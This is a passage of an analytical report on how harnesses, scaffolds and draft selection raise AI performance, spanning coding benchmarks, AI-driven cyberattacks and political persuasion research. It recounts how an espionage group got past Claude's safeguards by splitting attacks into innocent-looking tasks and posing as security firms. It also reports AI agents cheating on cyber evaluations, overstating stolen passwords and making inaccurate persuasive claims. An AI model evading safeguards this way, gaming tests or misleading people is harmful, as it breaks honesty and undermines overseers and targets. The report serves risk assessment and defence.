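The choice of harness tends to matter most when one harness makes the model lose information it needs. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens of text at a time, which is very little for a coding task. A harness that shortened old results as space ran out and stepped in when the model got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

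ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, is a more extreme case. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

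ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later measured a similar effect itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in one that used OpenAI's memory features. The second run also cost about a third less.

Once a harness supplies the basics, extra engineering seems to add much less. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on long series of coding requests, comparing mini-SWE-agent with three harnesses that were more elaborate. None of the three clearly improved on mini-SWE-agent for any model, and they did clearly worse in five of the twelve comparisons.

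These results make any system-level lead harder to measure. Even a "bare" agent needs some harness to take actions, and a poor harness makes the base model look weaker, which exaggerates the engineered system's lead. Much of that apparent lead could disappear when someone turns on two settings that every customer can use.

### Poetiq's three-week lead

In November 2025 a small AI company, Poetiq, took first place on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC Prize puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A solver that writes its rule as a program can check it automatically on the example pairs, because a correct program must reproduce the second grid in each.

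Poetiq's system used what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls a refinement loop, which improves a program for one puzzle step by step using feedback. Typically, the model proposes programs, the harness runs them on the puzzle's examples, and the model revises them based on the errors. This check eliminates most bad guesses, though a program can fit every example and still have the wrong rule.

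Poetiq announced its preliminary result on 20 November, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). ARC Prize (2025) then verified the score on puzzles that it does not publish:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower reasoning version | 45% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's system | 54% | about $31 |

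The system scored 23 points higher than its base model but cost about 38 times as much. It beat Google's own version at less than half the price.

On 11 December, three weeks after Poetiq's announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reported 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro without Poetiq's system. The standard reasoning version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored 52.9%, up from 17.6% for its predecessor. Several large developers were reporting their ARC scores and had a reason to improve them, so a lead in a less popular field might have lasted longer. ARC Prize also suspected that the models had seen a lot of ARC data in training, because Gemini 3 Deep Think had used the puzzles' standard colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned them.

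Poetiq moved its system to GPT-5.2 and, after changes to the prompt and code, reached 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. That score is not directly comparable with those on the unpublished set. By summer 2026, Claude Opus 5 alone scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

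ARC Prize had expected refinement to move "behind the API", meaning into the services that AI developers sell. Reasoning models already did some of it by proposing an answer, checking it against the examples and starting again if it failed. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think 138,000.

### Models that write harnesses

Models can now do much of the harness engineering themselves. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and detailed records of earlier harnesses, then writes new ones for a fixed model. According to the abstract, these harnesses beat the best hand-built ones on TerminalBench-2.

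The process can be quite short. *HERO* (2026) ran this method on four programming and database benchmarks with GPT-5 as the designer. The search took 4 to 11 rounds of three harnesses each, or 12 to 33 candidates. The designer worked from 50 or 100 example tasks. A small team could do this if it had enough tasks with automatic scores.

*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* tested what information an agent needs to design a harness. The full method scored 64.0% on one benchmark. It scored 57.0% without records of the harness's behaviour and an accompanying handbook, and 58.5% without research into outside designs. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, removing the records and handbook lowered the score from 79.5% to 76.4%, a difference that chance might explain.

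Picking the highest-scoring of many harnesses favours lucky ones, as it does with forecasting bots. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, as Liu and Han found, the score on 100 tasks has a random error of about 2.5 points. The best of 33 equally good harnesses would then score about five points above their average by chance. Testing the winner on new tasks removes this bias, and this is easy when software can score the tasks.

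Models also build tools while they work. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote programs to read the game board, predict moves and plan routes. For a maze game, it first wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and moving guards. An engineer would once have built these tools into the harness in advance.

Automation makes an engineering lead easier to build. A group with a few dozen scored examples can get a specialised harness without a large team, and can repeat the search when a new model comes out. But a competitor can run the same search without seeing the group's code, and so can an attacker, who can often tell at once whether an intrusion has worked. The next model may also need less scaffolding. One customer quoted in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 announcement had replaced a "fragile, multi-agent system" with a single agent and a one-line prompt. The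 testimonial isn't a controlled test, but it fits what happened to Poetiq's first lead. If anyone can generate the harness, a lasting advantage has to come from something else, such as better examples or a better way to check results.

### When the answer comes late or never

Forecasters can't use a refinement loop in the same way. If a model gives a ceasefire a 30% chance of failing by June, no test in March can show that the estimate needs revising. Software can check whether related probabilities are consistent, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

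Engineers can instead use past forecasting questions to improve the harness as a whole. An automated search could test dozens of harnesses this way, but it would tend to select any that found leaked answers, much as the coding agents found official fixes online. To confirm that the winner works, engineers have to test it on questions about future events and wait for the outcomes. A single forecast is also much weaker evidence than a passed coding test, because a good forecaster will often give a 30% chance to something that happens.

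No test can show that a negotiated agreement works the way a passing test can for code. The Habermas Machine uses a reward model to predict how people will vote on drafts, but the predictions can be wrong, so generating thousands of drafts could turn up one that the model greatly overrates. The parties themselves can vote on only a few drafts, and their approval doesn't show that the agreement will last. Smaller parts of the job are easier to check, such as whether a draft stays within each side's stated limits. Coding agents can also help build the software for a negotiation or verification tool, since much of that work is ordinary programming.

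The importance of the base model probably carries over to forecasting. In Bridgewater's tests, replacing o3 with GPT-5 changed the forecasting score by more than the entire pipeline had added to o3 alone. But an outside system could stay ahead for longer in forecasting than on ARC-AGI-2, where the lead was very short. AI developers can train directly on tasks with automatic checks, and they have less to train on when answers come late. The outside system's builders would also take longer to find out whether it was ahead.

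## Hacking tools built from the same parts

A hacking agent works in the same kind of loop as a coding agent, and it can usually tell when it has succeeded, because it then has access it should not have. Engineers need few new parts to turn one kind of agent into the other.

There are also legitimate reasons to build hacking tools. Companies pay for penetration testing, or red teaming, in which experts break into a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. Developers have built AI frameworks that automate this work, and since 2025 criminals and spies have used such tools against real targets.

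### How long misuse took

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to help defenders. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and repair flaws in real software projects. At the semifinal in August 2024, the entries produced 15 distinct repairs and found one real flaw in SQLite3, a widely used database program, according to DARPA (2024). The final took place a year later, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced Team Atlanta as the winner. To compete in the final, teams had to agree to publish their systems as open source afterwards, and all seven finalists' systems are now available.

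None of the seven is among the attack frameworks that European security agencies named in November 2026, 15 months after the final. This is only weak evidence that nobody has misused them, because an attacker could search a program for flaws in private without revealing which tool found them.

HexStrike AI attracted attackers' interest much sooner. It connects language models to more than 150 security tools and turns a vague instruction into a series of steps. Check Point Research, part of a security company, notes that the framework was meant for red teams but attackers "quickly tried to repurpose it". Security Affairs' *Crooks turn HexStrike AI into a weapon for fresh vulnerabilities* quotes the company's finding that posts about using it appeared on the dark web within hours of its release. The posts concerned flaws in Citrix network equipment that became public on 26 August 2025, about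 a week before Check Point (2025) published its warning.

These posts show interest and perhaps attempts, but no confirmed break-in. SC Media (2025) reports that attackers were already exploiting the most serious of the flaws when Citrix disclosed it, so attacks on that equipment did not depend on HexStrike. Check Point, which sells protection against such attacks, also projected that such a framework could cut the time to develop an attack from days or weeks to under ten minutes.

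Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic had first released Claude Code in February 2025, at most seven months before the group used it in the operation.

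The group's framework resembled the centralised teams in Google's comparison. One instance of Claude divided the work into small tasks and others carried them out. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, and the group's own code mainly connected them to Claude and tracked progress. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In a case Anthropic had identified three months earlier, people were still directing the intrusions themselves.

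Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the group had to check its results.

By late 2026, such attacks were no longer isolated. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* about "agentic offensive frameworks", its term for AI red-teaming tools that attackers have turned on real targets. The warning describes what the NCSC had seen since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The most prominent framework was Artex, reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

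The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that agencies in Italy and Switzerland issued similar warnings. The security company Kaspersky also described a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, in which the attackers used the CyberStrikeAI framework once they were inside a network.

| Tool | Available from | Reported misuse | Lag | Type of evidence |
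|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge finalists' systems | August 2025 | None in the November 2026 warnings | Over 15 months, if any | No reported use |
| HexStrike AI | By early September 2025 | Dark-web posts | Hours | Talk of use |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | Espionage campaign detected in September 2025 | At most seven months | Observed use |
| Red-teaming frameworks such as Artex | Various dates | Marked rise from September 2026 | About a year after HexStrike | Observed use |

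The lags for observed use are upper limits, because attackers start before anyone catches them. The year between the first talk about HexStrike and the rise in attacks is harder to interpret. Frameworks were already available in 2025, so something else, possibly the models, was probably holding most attackers back. Martin reports that the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of frameworks, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The scaffolds may therefore have spread first and become widely useful to criminals only when good enough models were cheap.

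Withdrawing a tool after attackers have adopted it does little to stop its use. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and discontinued the open-source version about two months later because attackers were abusing it. By then, other developers had copied it more than 1,300 times on GitHub, and The Hacker News found that some copies were still available.

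### What $36 adds to a fixed model

These incidents don't show how much of the attackers' success came from the scaffold and how much from the model. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), most of them at Princeton, measured part of this in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They tested how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with less than $36 of computing (eight hours on an H100 chip). The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, and got no help from human experts or stronger models.

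They tested five methods:

- **Repeated attempts:** the agent starts again from the beginning until one attempt succeeds.
- **Longer attempts:** the agent can issue more commands before it has to stop.
- **Prompt refinement:** after a failure, the model reads the record of what happened and adds advice to the prompt for the next attempt.
- **Workflow refinement:** the model proposes new versions of the agent's scaffold and tests them on practice tasks.
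- **Self-training:** the researchers fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts.

Only self-training changes the model's weights. The test used 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The original agent solved 58% of them (about 21) on average in a single attempt. Prompt refinement, the best method within the $36 budget, raised this to at least 81% (about 29) and takes only one extra model call per attempt.

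The two figures measure different things. The first is the success rate of one attempt, while the second counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. For repeated attempts, the researchers used a standard formula. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 runs has a 25% chance in one attempt and an 84% chance in five. Much of the improvement therefore comes from being allowed to fail, although prompt refinement did better than the same number of plain repeats.

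How often an attacker can fail depends on the target. Someone who has copied a program can attack the copy as often as they like, but a live system may lock an account or raise an alarm after a few errors, and the attacker can't reset it and try again. Wei and colleagues expect attackers in that position to improve their agents beforehand, through self-training or workflow refinement. Both methods worked, but they took more computing, so they gained less on a small computing budget. Self-training on only 33 successful attempts made the model better at new puzzles. Longer training made its attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less.

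An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they break into can also get many attempts by choosing many targets. With a 10% chance at each of 30 independent targets, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The espionage group that Anthropic caught targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against only a handful. An alarm at one target would not have stopped the group from moving on to the next.

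The 40% figure may not apply to current models or serious targets, because the puzzles were few and easy and the model was small even for 2025. But the researchers deliberately kept to simple methods. A real attacker could add web browsing, study the agent's failures by hand or spend far more than $36.

### What a better model adds

A newer model can succeed at attacks that an older one fails every time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months designing, building and securing. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in, and it followed many recommended security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed.

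Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. Twelve successes out of twelve imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. Seven months earlier, in April 2026, the best model AISI had tested, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a smaller and weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts.

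Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found smaller but still large differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In tests on real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category. On a separate set of complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

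These results fit the coding benchmarks, where the model usually mattered more than the harness. According to Constantin, the newer models also built and repaired their own tools during the attack, which AISI had not seen before on its simulated networks. This looks like another case of absorption.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test shows what the models can do, but users of the public versions would face safeguards, and many real companies would have someone watching for intruders.

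A determined user can remove any safeguards from an open model, and open models are not far behind closed ones. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in closed models' performance. If they do, attackers will be able to put the new models into frameworks they already have.

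### Why safety tests need scaffolds

AI developers and government institutes test models for dangerous skills before release. Tests that give the model only a simple harness and a few attempts will understate what a user can build with it. Wei and colleagues compared the methods of several earlier tests. One hacking benchmark allowed 3 attempts per task, OpenAI's test of o3 used 12, and Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 30. The UK and US institutes allowed 10 when they tested o1 together, with up to 100 rounds of commands in each attempt. None of the tests let the model refine its prompt or workflow, although prompt refinement was the most effective method in the Princeton experiment.

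Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving, and publish evidence that it has stopped. They also recommend testing separately for targets that allow unlimited retries and targets that don't. If retries are unlimited, a score of 58% could mean that an attacker will almost certainly get in eventually.

Later work confirms that the budget matters. According to AISI, raising the limit on computing changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the best models seem to be improving. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents' success at hacking puzzles climbs steadily with spending. A success rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also states the budget, and the right budget is whatever a plausible attacker could afford. A criminal hoping for a large ransom could afford far more than the $168 that GPT-6.2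 Astra typically needed to break into Zero Energy.

Evaluators can't invent every scaffold themselves, so in November 2024 AISI offered to pay outsiders for agent scaffolds that would help it assess dangerous capabilities. Automated harness design, which worked well for coding, could produce some of these scaffolds more cheaply.

To test a safeguard against a scaffold, evaluators also have to run the whole scaffold and check whether anything detects an attack spread across many requests. The group that Anthropic caught got past Claude's training by splitting each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and by claiming to work for security firms. A test that sends the model one openly harmful request at a time would have missed this. Anthropic's monitoring did eventually detect the campaign, because the activity went on for so long.

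A single test before release also goes out of date. People keep improving what they build around a model after its release, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once a better scaffold appears. New models arrive quickly too. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months. Evaluators should therefore retest a model when a notably better scaffold appears, and retest old scaffolds on each new model.

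Hacking agents, like coding agents, cheat on tests. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so someone has to read the records of successful runs before those runs count as evidence of hacking skill.

### The defenders' case

Defenders can use the same systems, and they have some advantages over attackers. They can examine all of their own source code and settings, test as often as they like without having to avoid detection, and fix the flaws they find. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that agents can both find and fix flaws. AISI has used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform, and Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from its espionage investigation.

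The attacks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 also relied on familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces. According to Martin, the agency said that established good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The frameworks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI tools would increase attacks on known flaws in systems without the latest security fixes, and the 2026 attacks largely fit that forecast. An organisation that installs updates promptly and closes unused access has probably removed most of the risk of such attacks.

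That reassurance may not last, because two models broke into Zero Energy every time even though it followed many of the same good practices. The NCSC was describing attackers who mostly use cheap models, whereas AISI tested the strongest models available. If cheap models reach the same level, basic precautions will stop a smaller share of attacks. However, AISI's network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show whether a security team would have noticed the intrusion in time. Even GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15 hours per run, which would have given an alert team a good chance to respond. The NCSC nevertheless called the result a "major step change" in the title of its response.

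Money may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* compared hacking with the work of a security operations centre, where analysts search records to work out what happened in an incident. The strongest models came close to their best performance on the defensive task within about 20 tool calls, while success at hacking kept rising with spending. Good AI help with investigations is therefore fairly cheap, so small organisations could afford it, but a defender can't match a richer attacker simply by running the same agent for longer. On the defensive side, the comparison covers only investigation. Defenders searching their own software for flaws would probably benefit from more spending, as attackers do.

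Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the repair. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects AI to uncover many hidden flaws in a short time and has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". Organisations have to test each update to make sure it doesn't break something else, and they can't update some old equipment at all. Publishing a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. The talk about HexStrike began within about a week of Citrix's disclosure, and many organisations take longer than that to update their systems.

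Martin says that David Chismon, another senior NCSC official, expects AI to benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not yet reliable enough. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* similarly argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is that an attacker's agent that fails at one company can try another, while a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a server could stop a hospital from working. Until defensive agents are more reliable, defenders will have to keep people involved in decisions that attackers can automate.

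Repair tools still have a clear advantage over tools that only attack. An attacker gains nothing from the part of a system that writes and tests patches, while the maintainers of a small open-source project may have no other way to get that help. This makes DARPA's decision to publish the finalists' systems easier to justify than the release of a framework like HexStrike, even though both contain parts that attackers could use. Maintainers would benefit more if they could run such systems before each release, when they can fix a flaw without persuading anyone to install an update.

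## Political persuasion by selecting among drafts

A second model can predict whether an argument will change someone's mind, but no program can test this before the person reads it, the way a hacking agent can test whether it has broken in. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried such predictions as part of a study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* later published. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 models, which argued for positions drawn from a list of 707. Several of the researchers work at AISI, which also ran the Zero Energy hacking test.

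### How the experiments worked

Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for 2 to 10 exchanges (nine minutes on average), and then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the persuaded group minus the average final rating in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the two groups finish at 58 and 50, the effect is 8 points. Those 8 points could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people changing their minds completely, so they don't translate directly into votes.

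The researchers varied the model, the persuasion strategy in its prompt and whether it had personal information about the participant. They also fine-tuned some models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, and gave some a second model that selected among their drafts.

With selection, the chatbot writes 12 possible replies at each turn, or 20 in the third experiment. A reward model predicts how much each reply would change the participant's opinion, and the participant sees only the one with the highest score. To build the reward model, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations whose effects they had measured.

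The Habermas Machine has the same structure, but its reward model predicts which drafts people will endorse, not how far they will move toward a position that someone else chose in advance. Its users also see several winning drafts, whereas people targeted by a persuasion system never see the alternatives.

A simple formula shows when selection helps. Suppose the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with those effects. Picking the highest-scoring of k drafts then raises the expected effect by

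r × σ × m

where m is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so eight more drafts increase the gain by only about 15%. If the drafts are all alike, σ is small and even a perfect reward model adds little.

### What made the models more persuasive

The table puts the main results on the same 0–100 scale.

| Change | Added effect | Effect before the change |
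|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in training | +1.6 | 10.6 |
| Selection among drafts, open models | +2.3 | 7.3 |
| Selection among drafts, commercial models | +0.6 | 9.8 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | +2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | +0.4 | 8.5 |

Among open models with the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in computing added 1.8 points. At that rate, selecting among drafts added as much as a nearly twentyfold increase in computing would. Selection helped commercial models much less, possibly because their drafts varied less. Fine-tuning on successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

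The commercial developers' own training also made a large difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two are the same size. They estimated that the best combination of model, prompt, personalisation and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who disagreed at the start, they estimated an effect of 26.1 points.

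The most persuasive models supplied the most information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. Selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points, so the reward model probably also favoured better claims or better ways of presenting them. The 0.35 figure is rough because the rate of 0.3 comes from comparing different prompts.

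### The cost in accuracy

Changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Selecting among drafts lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points for open models. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

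The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, the false claims appear because a model fitting 25 claims into a short chat starts to include weaker ones. The reward model was trained only on changes in opinion, so its training did not penalise persuasive falsehoods. A developer could also score the drafts for accuracy.

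### What a small open model gained

Selection raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. This matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said the results showed that fine-tuning can make a tiny, publicly available model as persuasive as a huge commercial one.

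That description is a little misleading. Fine-tuning the open models made no clear difference. The gain came from a fine-tuned GPT-4o that read every draft, so the complete system was not small and depended on OpenAI. An operator who wanted to avoid commercial models would need an open reward model, which should be easier to build now that open models are much better.

Training data is a larger expense. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours of participants' time, which would cost roughly £100,000 at £12 an hour. A political party or government could easily afford this, but a lone activist probably could not.

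### Selection on unwitting Reddit users

An operator can also select among drafts without a specially trained reward model. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes an experiment on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers replied through AI-powered accounts without telling the users. For each post, language models wrote 16 replies. Another language model then compared the replies in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner.

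Users of the forum give a mark called a delta to comments that change their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that 17% of the generic AI replies earned a delta, as did 18% of those that used personal details inferred from the user's earlier posts, compared with 3% of human comments. Only 9% of replies from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas received one, which fits the weak results of fine-tuning in the UK experiments.

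Every AI reply had won a tournament, so the experiment doesn't show how much selection contributed. Users of this forum have also asked for counterarguments, which makes them easier to persuade than most people. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded those that were later deleted.

### Newer models and other targets

Current models can be very persuasive without any selection among drafts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave leading models only a prompt that emphasised information. The models beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, with an effect of about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters' 8.3. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Much of its advantage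 therefore came from how much it could write.

Models of the same generation also differ in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four commercial models in conversations about the minimum wage and university tuition for immigrants. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be the most persuasive.

Developers can also use predicted changes in belief to train the chatbot itself, so that it no longer needs a second model to pick its replies. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) did this with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 25.8% for a prompted Claude Haiku 4.5. Rewarding only changes in belief gave 19.2%, and rewarding only final acceptance gave at most 35.8%. Rewarding both worked best, because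 a person can become more sympathetic without agreeing to anything.

The same gap appears between political opinions and actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations with AI made people more likely to sign a real petition, by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The information prompt, for example, was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. A reward model trained on opinions could therefore pick poor drafts for a petition drive, so an organiser would do better to train it on signatures.

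### Outside paid surveys

The participants in the *Science* study were volunteers paid to chat. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, so their average of seven suggests real interest, but few people seek out a political argument with a chatbot. GPT-4o's effect also faded, with between 36% and 42% of it remaining a month later. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which covers experiments on elections in three countries and a ballot measure, found that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

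In a field experiment, a chatbot changed opinions far more through one openly persuasive chat than through eight weeks of covert argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks. Another group had a single openly persuasive chat at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

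The main problem was that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. Even among those who received an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because the mentions were brief. The targeted participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

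Velez and colleagues tested only instructions, not training for persuasion. Selecting among drafts might have made each mention more effective, but it would not have made people talk about basic income more often. It could also make covert persuasion harder to spot in a single reply, since the model might have written any of the drafts anyway. Auditors would have to compare many replies to the same questions, as the researchers recommend.

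Political campaigns avoid the shortage of openings by contacting voters themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns in the US midterms used chatbots to text voters, sometimes to change their minds. The campaigns gave the chatbots approved material and instructions. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor messaged more than a million voters and started over 10,000 conversations, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the group targeted voters it had identified as undecided.

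About 1% of the people contacted had a conversation. If each conversation had been as effective as the open chat about basic income, the campaign would have gained about 2,100 votes, or 0.2% of the people it messaged. The real gain was probably smaller, since opinions about basic income are easier to change than votes in a partisan race. For a campaign like this, getting more people to reply would matter more than picking slightly better replies. Some people in the industry doubt that AI will help much with that. They told NPR that political texts are a limited and annoying tool (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026).

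There is no clear evidence that any campaign uses a second model to select replies. The closest reported practice is the AI focus group, in which simulated voters react to a campaign's ideas. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) presents this as a coming trend and asks whether the simulations resemble real voters. A campaign that trusted them could easily use them to rank drafts.

### How long a change of purpose takes

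Someone could turn an AI mediator into a persuader while keeping most of its design. They would need to give the drafting model a new prompt and train the reward model on changes in opinion instead of rankings. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected data on opinion change, trained a reward model and tested it in two further experiments in just over five months, from December 2024 to May 2025. The Reddit researchers had an existing language model judge the drafts, so changing its purpose could require only rewriting an instruction.

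Neither project is evidence that anyone copied the Habermas Machine. Picking the best of several drafts is a general technique, and both projects were under way by the end of 2024, the year the Habermas Machine paper appeared. Persuasion can also be useful. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A reward model that helps reduce such belief could help spread it if its operator reversed the target. The engineering is therefore unlikely to delay misuse by more than a few months, though finding people willing to talk may take longer.

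## How long a system-level lead lasts

Of the nine systems and techniques discussed so far that improved on a base model, only two have a known date on which a model without the added parts caught up. Medprompt's lead lasted ten months and Poetiq's lasted three weeks. For the other seven, there are only estimates, partial comparisons or no data.

| System | Gain over its base model | Time until a model without it caught up | On a newer model |
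|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster | Brier score 12% better than o3 | Not tested | Less accurate on GPT-5 than on o3 |
| Best Metaculus bots, fall 2025 | 5 to 11 points over a simple GPT-5 bot | About nine months (estimate) | 17 elaborate bots beat the best simple one in spring 2026 |
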